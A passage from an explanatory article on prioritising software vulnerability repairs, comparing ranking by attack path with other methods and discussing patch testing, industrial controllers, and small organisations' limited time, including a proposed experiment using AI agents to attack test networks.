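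Ranking by path is the only one of the three methods that takes the company's own network into account. At the invented company, it identifies the stolen password and the over-powerful build account, neither of which has a CVE entry or could appear in KEV. It also gives a company a better reason to postpone repairs than a low score. If 200 of the October flaws affect the dairy's computers but only six lie on a path to the plant or the customer records, the dairy can test those six first. If the map is incomplete, though, an important flaw could be left among the other 194.

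The argument is persuasive, but none of the attack-graph studies or company accounts described in the earlier sections measured whether ranking by path leads to fewer breaches than the alternatives. They measured how fast a tool ran, how many known flaws it covered or whether its paths were real. Fewer breaches among a vendor's customers wouldn't show that ranking by path works either, because those customers may be richer or more careful than other organisations.

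AI agents have made a proper experiment on repair order affordable. Researchers could build three copies of one network, spend the same number of hours repairing each in a different order, and let agents attack all three. A median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a hundred attacks on each copy would cost roughly $50,000. The researchers would have to plan the repairs from a map as incomplete as a real company's, or the result would overstate how well the path method works.

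Until someone does this, it is sensible to fix exploited flaws that attackers can reach first, then weaknesses that lie on several predicted paths, and leave the rest to the routine schedule. Automatic updates need no ranking, so they should continue wherever they are safe.

### Objections to early repair

An attacker may replace a repaired link, as XBOW did with one stage of its Chrome chain. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of finding a substitute for any link the defender repairs, one repair leaves 30 percent of the original danger. A second repair elsewhere on the path reduces it to 9 percent if the two chances are independent, which they may not be. Fixing a single flaw therefore may not close the path. Removing an access right is less affected by this problem. If the dairy's nightly order program can no longer change prices, a thief who steals its key can't use it to change them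 either, whichever flaw exposed the key.

Patches sometimes break the systems they protect, and a company that has lost a day's work to a bad update will be slow to install the next. Whether to test a patch first depends on the expected loss from installing it untested and the expected loss from waiting. Suppose an untested patch has a 2 percent chance of stopping the dairy's ordering system, at a cost of £30,000, so the expected loss is £600. Testing would remove this risk but take eleven days, and a breach through the unpatched flaw would cost £1 million. Waiting is the worse choice if the chance of a breach in those eleven days is above 0.06 percent, or about 2 percent a year. Most companies should probably assume the chance is higher than that for a flaw on a predicted path from the internet, but they can wait to patch a flaw that nobody can reach.

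Operators of industrial equipment often have no such choice. Xiao and colleagues point out that industrial controllers and medical devices may have fixed maintenance periods, contracts that require them to keep running, or built-in software that only the manufacturer can change. A patch for a controller in the bottling plant may take years to arrive, and if the manufacturer has gone out of business, it will never come. The realistic response is to block the predicted attack path, which the dairy can do by separating the plant's network from the office's and letting only one well-guarded computer connect to the controller. This also protects against unknown flaws in the controller, but only while the separation holds. Designers can overlook mistakes that break it, as they did with the router on Zero Energy.

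Smaller organisations have the opposite difficulty. They could patch most of their software today, but nobody has time to do it, let alone draw an attack graph. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects are often short of time too, and Anthropic says it agrees on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending many reports to one project. For a hospital with two administrators, the most useful fixes are those that need no decision from them, such as automatic browser updates. Their time is better spent on the few tasks no supplier can do for them, above all removing old, unused accounts and permissions.
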